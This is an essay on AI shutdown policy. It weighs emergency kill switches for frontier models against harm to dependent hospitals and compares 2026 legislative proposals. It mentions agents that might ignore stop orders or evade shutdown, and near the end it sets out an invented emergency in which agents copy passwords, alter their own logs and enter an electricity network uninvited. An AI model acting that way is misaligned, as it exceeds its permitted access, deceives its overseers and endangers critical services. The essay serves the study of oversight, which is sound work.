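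Officials will usually know least about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, and a sudden shutdown would cause five deaths a day until hospitals adjusted. If each day of operation carried a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected loss would be 100 deaths a day, and officials should stop the model. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be one death a day, and the shutdown would do more harm. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new model, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

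This uncertainty favours a short shutdown, because officials can lift a mistaken one within days but could not undo a pandemic. This argument weakens over time, as the shutdown does more harm and officials have had longer to investigate.

*Deployment Corrections* points out that nuclear plants, financial markets and lifts all have emergency stops. A reactor shutdown is tolerable because grid operators keep capacity in reserve, so other power stations can cover the loss. Hospitals that depend on a frontier model may have no such backup if it is shut down.

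### The objection from critical services

*Deployment Corrections* acknowledged in 2023 that a sudden shutdown could itself kill people if emergency services or power companies relied on the model. It also warned that developers might hesitate to shut down a dangerous model for fear of losing customers to less cautious competitors, and suggested countering this with regulation, industry standards or financial incentives.

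California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and fully, and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left developers to judge that risk. They know their models well but may not know which hospitals use them through a vendor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, so the infrastructure requirement remains untested.

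In July 2026 two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a similar duty for officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow or shut down their models. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the general rules on shutdown. In an emergency order, however, the action would only have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the department would not explicitly have to weigh the harm of stopping a model.

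The case for stopping a model that might cause a catastrophe holds even when hospitals and other critical services depend on it, because the catastrophe would harm them too. Their dependence is a strong reason to prepare them in advance, and to stop their use of the model last if that use is the least dangerous.

### Preparing for a halt without notice

Users can cope with an immediate shutdown if they have already done the work they would otherwise do during a wind-down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on *Deployment Corrections*, adds that developers need continuous monitoring and predetermined thresholds for acting. Most of the remaining preparation concerns users.

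The provider should keep an older model running that accepts requests in the same format, so that customers can switch by changing a setting. Hospitals should test and approve it before an emergency. Some critical work may not need a frontier model, since researchers tried a small one, GPT-5-mini, on paediatric triage. A hospital that already used the smaller model every day would not need to switch when a frontier model was shut down.

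**A register of critical users.** In June Anthropic lacked the customer data for a narrower shutdown because it had protected customers' privacy, as Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) points out. A register of hospitals and power companies would need less private information: what each organisation uses the model for, its access keys and a phone number that somebody answers at night. Software vendors would have to add the hospitals they serve. The provider would need to guard the register, because it would show attackers which accounts were likely to stay open.

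**Manual procedures.** An emergency department should agree with nearby hospitals on how to divert patients if it loses its triage scores. It should hold some of its practice in sorting patients by hand on a night shift, when extra nurses are hardest to find.

**Safe stopping points for agents.** Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave data inconsistent. If an agent is shut down while moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, for example, some records may be in the old database and some in the new. The hospital can avoid this by having the agent work in small batches and keeping the old database in use until someone has checked the whole transfer. An agent that makes payments needs a similar arrangement, so that a sudden stop never leaves a payment half recorded.

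Ordinary software should enforce these stopping points, because an agent acting against its operators might ignore a request to stop or claim to need more time. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and that also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim. Being able to stop one agent also makes a general shutdown less likely, if the operator can tell which agents are involved.

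UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed, would require data centres that run AI systems to hold regular emergency exercises and keep a secure channel to the government. Without a secure channel, someone could shut down a country's hospitals with a forged order. A good rehearsal would include users as well as data centres. The provider could receive a mock order, verify it and move critical users to an older model for an hour. Customers' contracts should allow such rehearsals, and *Deployment Corrections* recommends that contracts also allow emergency restrictions, so that a developer can act quickly without worrying about breach of contract.

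### Whether rival providers could take over

Rival providers could probably take over the critical work but perhaps not everything else. Suppose four providers each have 25 units of computing capacity and use 20. If one stops, the other three have 15 spare units for its 20 units of work. If hospitals and other critical services account for one of those 20 units, the rivals can easily serve them, but only if they get priority over the millions of people looking for another chatbot.

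Spare computing capacity at a rival provider is of little use to a hospital that has not approved the provider's model or signed a contract. The provider could reserve capacity for critical users for a small annual fee, much as power stations are paid to stand by. The hospital would also need to run its test cases on the reserve model periodically, because providers update and retire their models.

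A flaw common to all providers is much harder to deal with. If one jailbreak works on every frontier model, moving customers to a rival doesn't remove the danger. Stopping only one company's model would punish that company and barely slow the attackers, while stopping every model would remove the danger but leave customers with no frontier model to switch to. *Deployment Corrections* anticipates this problem. Its hypothetical incident with the leaked model ends in emergency meetings about whether to withdraw other companies' models or return them to less capable versions.

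When a frontier model is shut down because of a dangerous capability, the best backup is a model too weak to have it. A jailbreak of a small model is less worrying if the model knows too little about biological weapons to help anyone build one, and the model may still be good enough to triage patients. But an older model would be no safer if the fault lay in software it shared with the withdrawn one, and hospitals would then have to use manual procedures.

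### Emergency powers proposed in 2026

The June order showed that the US government could stop a frontier model within hours. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's main complaint was that no coherent legal framework governed when the government should do so. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism of later proposals, arguing that it is still unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would stop and when that would be justified.

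Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These principles would rule out an unexplained letter like the one the company received. But its statement contains no proposed deadlines or guidance for officials who must act before the technical facts are clear.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends published criteria for which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice an order gives and how a company can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, would carry out the safety review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only on the center's written finding. Congress would see the finding within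 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

An automatic expiry would stop officials from using an open-ended shutdown to bargain with a company. Requiring new evidence of danger for renewal is a mistake, though, because a model that is switched off produces little of it, and an order could lapse while the fault remained. It would be better to let officials renew the order if the developer had not shown that it had fixed the problem. The Council would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which could prevent officials from acting on a universal jailbreak until someone had used it.

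The *AI Kill Switch Act* has a similar gap. It would allow an emergency order only after an incident. Incidents include a model hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with its own shutdown, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The list does not include theft of a model's weights by people. A newly discovered jailbreak would probably not qualify either until it had caused serious harm. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which could lead to a dispute over whether an agent's escape from a test counts.

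Critics worry about the switch as well as the legal power. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that mandatory shutdown controls would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit, and compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to give the US government access to encrypted calls. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes a similar position in its title. This objection is more persuasive against a government-held remote control than against the bill, which would have the company operate the switch. Providers of hosted models can already turn them off, but a company would still need to protect its switch from intruders and from the model.

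The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would affect far more users than any order against a single model. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Two of these are the ability to automate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do both, so the ban could cover models that hospitals and companies now use.

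*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, mentions no transition period for users. It lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", which would give suppliers a strong reason to cut off customers on the first day. The proposed department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some models might eventually return without them, but the summary gives no timetable. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. Legislators could reduce the disruption by giving essential services a fixed time to move to permitted models.

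According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft bill by Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

Sobel's UK amendment would let a minister shut down an AI system or an entire data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk, but would not have to wait for mass casualties. Closing a data centre could also cut off hospitals that ran unrelated software there, and the centre could not reopen until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The High Court could order compensation in some cases, but the amendment would not require anyone to warn users.

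The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers in September, and adds that British companies need to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister can close a data centre in Britain but not one in Virginia, and cannot keep a foreign model running if its home government orders it shut down. The British government's own amendment, from October, focuses on learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

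### The first three days of an invented emergency

Suppose a developer's newest model triages patients in 300 hospitals, runs agents for thousands of companies and answers questions from the public. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers discover that some agents have copied passwords from a customer's computers and altered their own activity logs. The developer tells the government six hours later. Twelve hours after the discovery, nobody has been hurt, but a regional electricity company has found one of the agents in its network, where nobody had sent it.

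The table assumes that each proposal is law, that the model runs in the country concerned and that officials act two hours after they have enough evidence.

| Hour | *AI Kill Switch Act* | Atlantic Council's proposal | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer may stop the agents itself. It has 15 days to report the incident | The developer may stop the agents itself | The developer may stop the agents itself |
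| 8 | Officials order the agents stopped, because hiding actions from a monitor counts as an incident | Testers are still looking for broad, ongoing harm | The minister probably lacks evidence of a catastrophic risk |
| 14 | Officials can extend the order to the whole model | Testers may now have enough for a written finding, and any notice period begins | The minister can shut down the model or the data centre |
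| 24 | The developer should be telling users how the order affects them | With 24 hours' notice, the agents are still running | Nobody has to tell the hospitals |
| 38 | The model stays off | The 24-hour notice ends and the model stops | The model stays off |
| 56 | The developer's last chance to ask for reconsideration of the first order, which stays in force meanwhile | Congress must have the finding by hour 62 | The minister is preparing a report for Parliament |
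| 72 | Officials may still be considering the request, and the order has no end date | The order expires in about four weeks unless officials renew it | The minister has four to five days left to report |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would stop the agents soonest, but only because the developer reported voluntarily at hour 6. The Act's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for this kind of emergency. If the developer asked for reconsideration, officials would have five days to decide, and the request would be refused if they didn't respond. The developer could also go to court, but customers would have no deadline for the model's return or the order's end. The developer could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying, so it would be unlikely to delay the shutdown for customers' sake.

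The Atlantic Council's proposal would give the company and the public the clearest explanation, but it could leave the agents running the longest. It doesn't fix the length of the notice period, however, so the published criteria could set it at zero for a model acting against its operators. Anthropic's principles would call for evidence and a fair process at every stage, but they don't settle whether to stop the model at hour 8 or hour 14. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the model might already have been illegal because it could hack into computers. In that case, the hospitals would have faced their emergency when the ban took effect, possibly months before that Monday.

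A better law would combine the speed of the *AI Kill Switch Act* with the Council's written reasons and expiry date. At hour 8, officials would stop all agents and cut off public access without notice. The hospitals' requests give the model no passwords or tools, so the provider could keep processing them on isolated computers for a few more hours while a nurse checked every score. Meanwhile, the hospitals would switch to the older model they had already tested.

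Within 24 hours, the provider would phone everyone on its register of critical users. Government testers would spend the second day examining a saved copy of the model on computers with no outside connection. By Thursday morning, the authority would publish the conditions for restoring access, the date of its next review, and as much of its reasoning as it safely could.
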